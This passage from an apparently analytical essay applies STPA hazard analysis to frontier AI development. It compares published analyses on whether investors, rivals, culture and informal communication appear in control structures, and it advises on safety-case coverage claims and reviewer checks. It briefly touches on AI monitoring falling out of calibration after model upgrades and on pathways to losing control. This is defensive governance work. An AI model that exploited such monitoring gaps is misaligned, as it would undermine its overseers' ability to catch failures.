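| Rismani and colleagues | Varies across nine diagrams | Only as an obstacle to using STPA | Not named, though launch deadlines are causes | Cause: profit-driven culture | Cooperation as an input or output; miscommunication as a cause |
| Barrett and colleagues | Human operators | Cause: revenue and investors | Cause: competitive advantage | Cause, in part: complacency after a quiet period | Not named |
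| Carlucci and colleagues | Safety and Security Oversight | No investor among the controllers | No rival among the controllers | Trust and productivity pressure, in FRAM | Staff reports, in STECA |
| *What Will AI Do to Us?* | "Global polity" | Control action by capital markets | Controller, and a false belief between governments | Cause, in part: identities that filter feedback | Remedy: unofficial talks |

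Analysts chose to leave many of these gaps. Barrett and colleagues describe how executives, regulators and courts could form layers above the operators in their analysis, but leave those layers out to keep the study manageable. Carlucci and colleagues identified an executive-level safety officer for STECA, but used only a few controllers in their STPA to keep the model easy to interpret. *What Will AI Do to Us?* includes capital markets as a controller, so STPA evidently allows analysts to include funders.

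But the method makes some of these choices more likely. Rismani and colleagues drew their boundaries partly by what the people involved said they could meaningfully control, which follows the *Handbook*'s advice. This rule excludes rivals before the analyst has considered how much they matter.

There is less direct evidence that STPA makes it hard for analysts to include an influence when they want to. Rismani and colleagues write that describing every interaction as control or feedback limits how well an analyst can capture social influence and shared decisions. Their opinion carries some weight because they had drawn nine diagrams, but they present this as a known limitation of STPA and don't describe a case in which they tried to include such an influence and failed. They add that STPA's flexibility lets analysts either include social factors or leave them out.

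The FRAM result is also inconclusive. Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to ask which control actions could be unsafe, and FRAM to ask whether harm could occur even if the controls worked as designed. Gradual pressure is a natural answer to the second question, but they might also have found it with STPA if they had asked why each safeguard could weaken.

To tell whether something was left out of an analysis by choice or because it was hard to include, an analyst can try adding it. In the intelligence agency example, the analyst could put the agency's director above the operators, with the control action "set the number of staff who check unflagged messages". This action is unsafe if the director cuts the number while the AI is missing threats. Management fits easily into the analysis, so leaving it out was a choice.

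Suppose the operators are reluctant to question an AI agent that everyone at the agency admires. Like the example company's habit of silence, this reluctance has no sender, so the analyst can record it only after thinking of it independently of the method. STPA itself is therefore a large part of the reason an analysis would leave this influence out.

### What a safety case can claim

These gaps would matter more if a developer used an STPA to argue that its system was safe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, used the method to identify causal factors that could inform a company's safety case or help check its coverage. A safety case may include a coverage claim, which asserts that the hazard analysis has considered all relevant parts of the system. Whether an STPA can support this claim depends on how the claim is worded.

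If the example company's analyst completed the four basic steps, the company could reasonably write:

> We checked whether each of the nine control actions in the attached control structure could be unsafe in any of STPA's four ways. We wrote at least one loss scenario for every unsafe control action we found. The investors and the rival developer are outside the system boundary.

A reviewer can check this claim by looking for 36 answers and the matching scenarios. The claim is modest, because it would be true even if the analyst had never considered how the investors affect the release committee.

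The same analysis would not support this one:

> Our hazard analysis covers every cause of an unsafe release, including commercial pressure.

STPA allows the analyst to consider commercial pressure but does not require it, and more work on the same model would not justify a claim to have found every hazard. Barrett and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique is guaranteed to identify all hazards and all pathways to losing control.

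With some additional work, the company could make a third claim:

> For each controller, we asked how funding, rewards, competition, culture and informal communication could affect its decisions. For each influence we found, we recorded where it appears in the model or why we left it out.

This still doesn't promise that the analyst found everything, but it tells the reader that somebody looked.

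*What Will AI Do to Us?* examines 104 combinations based on 26 control actions and identifies 65 unsafe control actions, but these counts don't show how many important control actions are missing from the diagram. The author acknowledges that the analysis may miss failures caused by parties it treats as part of the environment. Yet the chapter ends by promising that the system will respond to each remedy as the analysis predicts, which STPA can't support. An analyst can show that a remedy blocks one path to a loss, but investors and developers may respond by finding another.

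Coverage claims also go out of date. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a model upgrade can immediately create a mismatch between the model and the company's monitoring, which was calibrated to the previous model. Rismani and colleagues found scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace existing safeguards. A coverage claim should therefore name the AI model and the date of the control structure. Claims about indirect influences should also be reviewed when there is a new funding contract or bonus scheme, even if the AI model is unchanged.

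### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should first check that the safety case states who is inside the boundary, who is outside it and why. The reviewer can then ask who could overrule, dismiss or underfund the highest controller. In the STPA by Carlucci and colleagues, that controller is Safety and Security Oversight, and whoever sets its budget could underfund it. If anyone has that power and is missing from the analysis, the company should add them or explain the omission.

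The reviewer should then ask for a record of where the analyst put each indirect influence. The STECA procedure is a good model for this. Carlucci and colleagues marked parts of the governance structure as absent when their sources did not specify them, rather than guess what the companies probably did. They then planned to judge each resulting requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown, and the example company's record could use the same three verdicts.

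| Influence | Place in the model | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second payment from the investors | Control action by the investors | The payment does not depend on a launch before testing ends | Violated: the contract requires a product on sale |
| Launch bonus | Control action by the chief executive | No bonus for a launch approved before testing ended | Violated: the bonus depends only on the planned date |
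| Rival's March launch | Belief in the committee's process model | Somebody checks the date before the committee discusses it | Violated: the committee relies on rumours and the press |
| Silence once a release date is set | Control action, "respond to a reported doubt" | The committee answers every doubt before it approves release | Unknown: nobody has interviewed the evaluators |
| An investor's hope for a launch soon | Left out | None | The analyst considers the payment terms more important |

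The last row may be the most useful to a reviewer, who can disagree with the reason recorded there. Without it, the reviewer would not know whether the analyst had rejected the influence or never thought of it.

The reviewer should also ask how the analyst produced the loss scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues used one instance of a language model to propose scenarios for each unsafe control action and a second instance to group them into general types. They warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage. Grouping can also hide motives. "Procedural delay" could cover both delays caused by a badly designed form and delays caused by a manager's fear of missing a launch date, so the reviewer needs to see the ungrouped scenarios.

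Finally, the reviewer can take causes that investigators have found in accidents and ask where each would appear in the model. This test exposes different gaps in the published analyses. BP ordered budget cuts at its refineries, but in the STPA by Carlucci and colleagues, no controller can give Safety and Security Oversight such an order. OceanGate silenced its staff with dismissals, but the chat-monitoring example by Barrett and colleagues excludes the management layer, which includes anyone who could dismiss an operator. NASA had an informal chain of command, but an analyst could not show one in *What Will AI Do to Us?* without first dividing each developer into its parts.

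None of these analyses was meant as a safety case for a real company, so their gaps are not faults. A developer who reused one of the control structures would need to fill the gaps first.

Accident findings are a weak check for competition, because investigators have rarely named it. The reviewer can supplement them with the scenario by Barrett and colleagues in which an organization relaxes its safeguards to gain an advantage. At the example company, the reviewer would ask who could shorten the ten weeks of testing if the rival launched first, and whether that person appears on the diagram.
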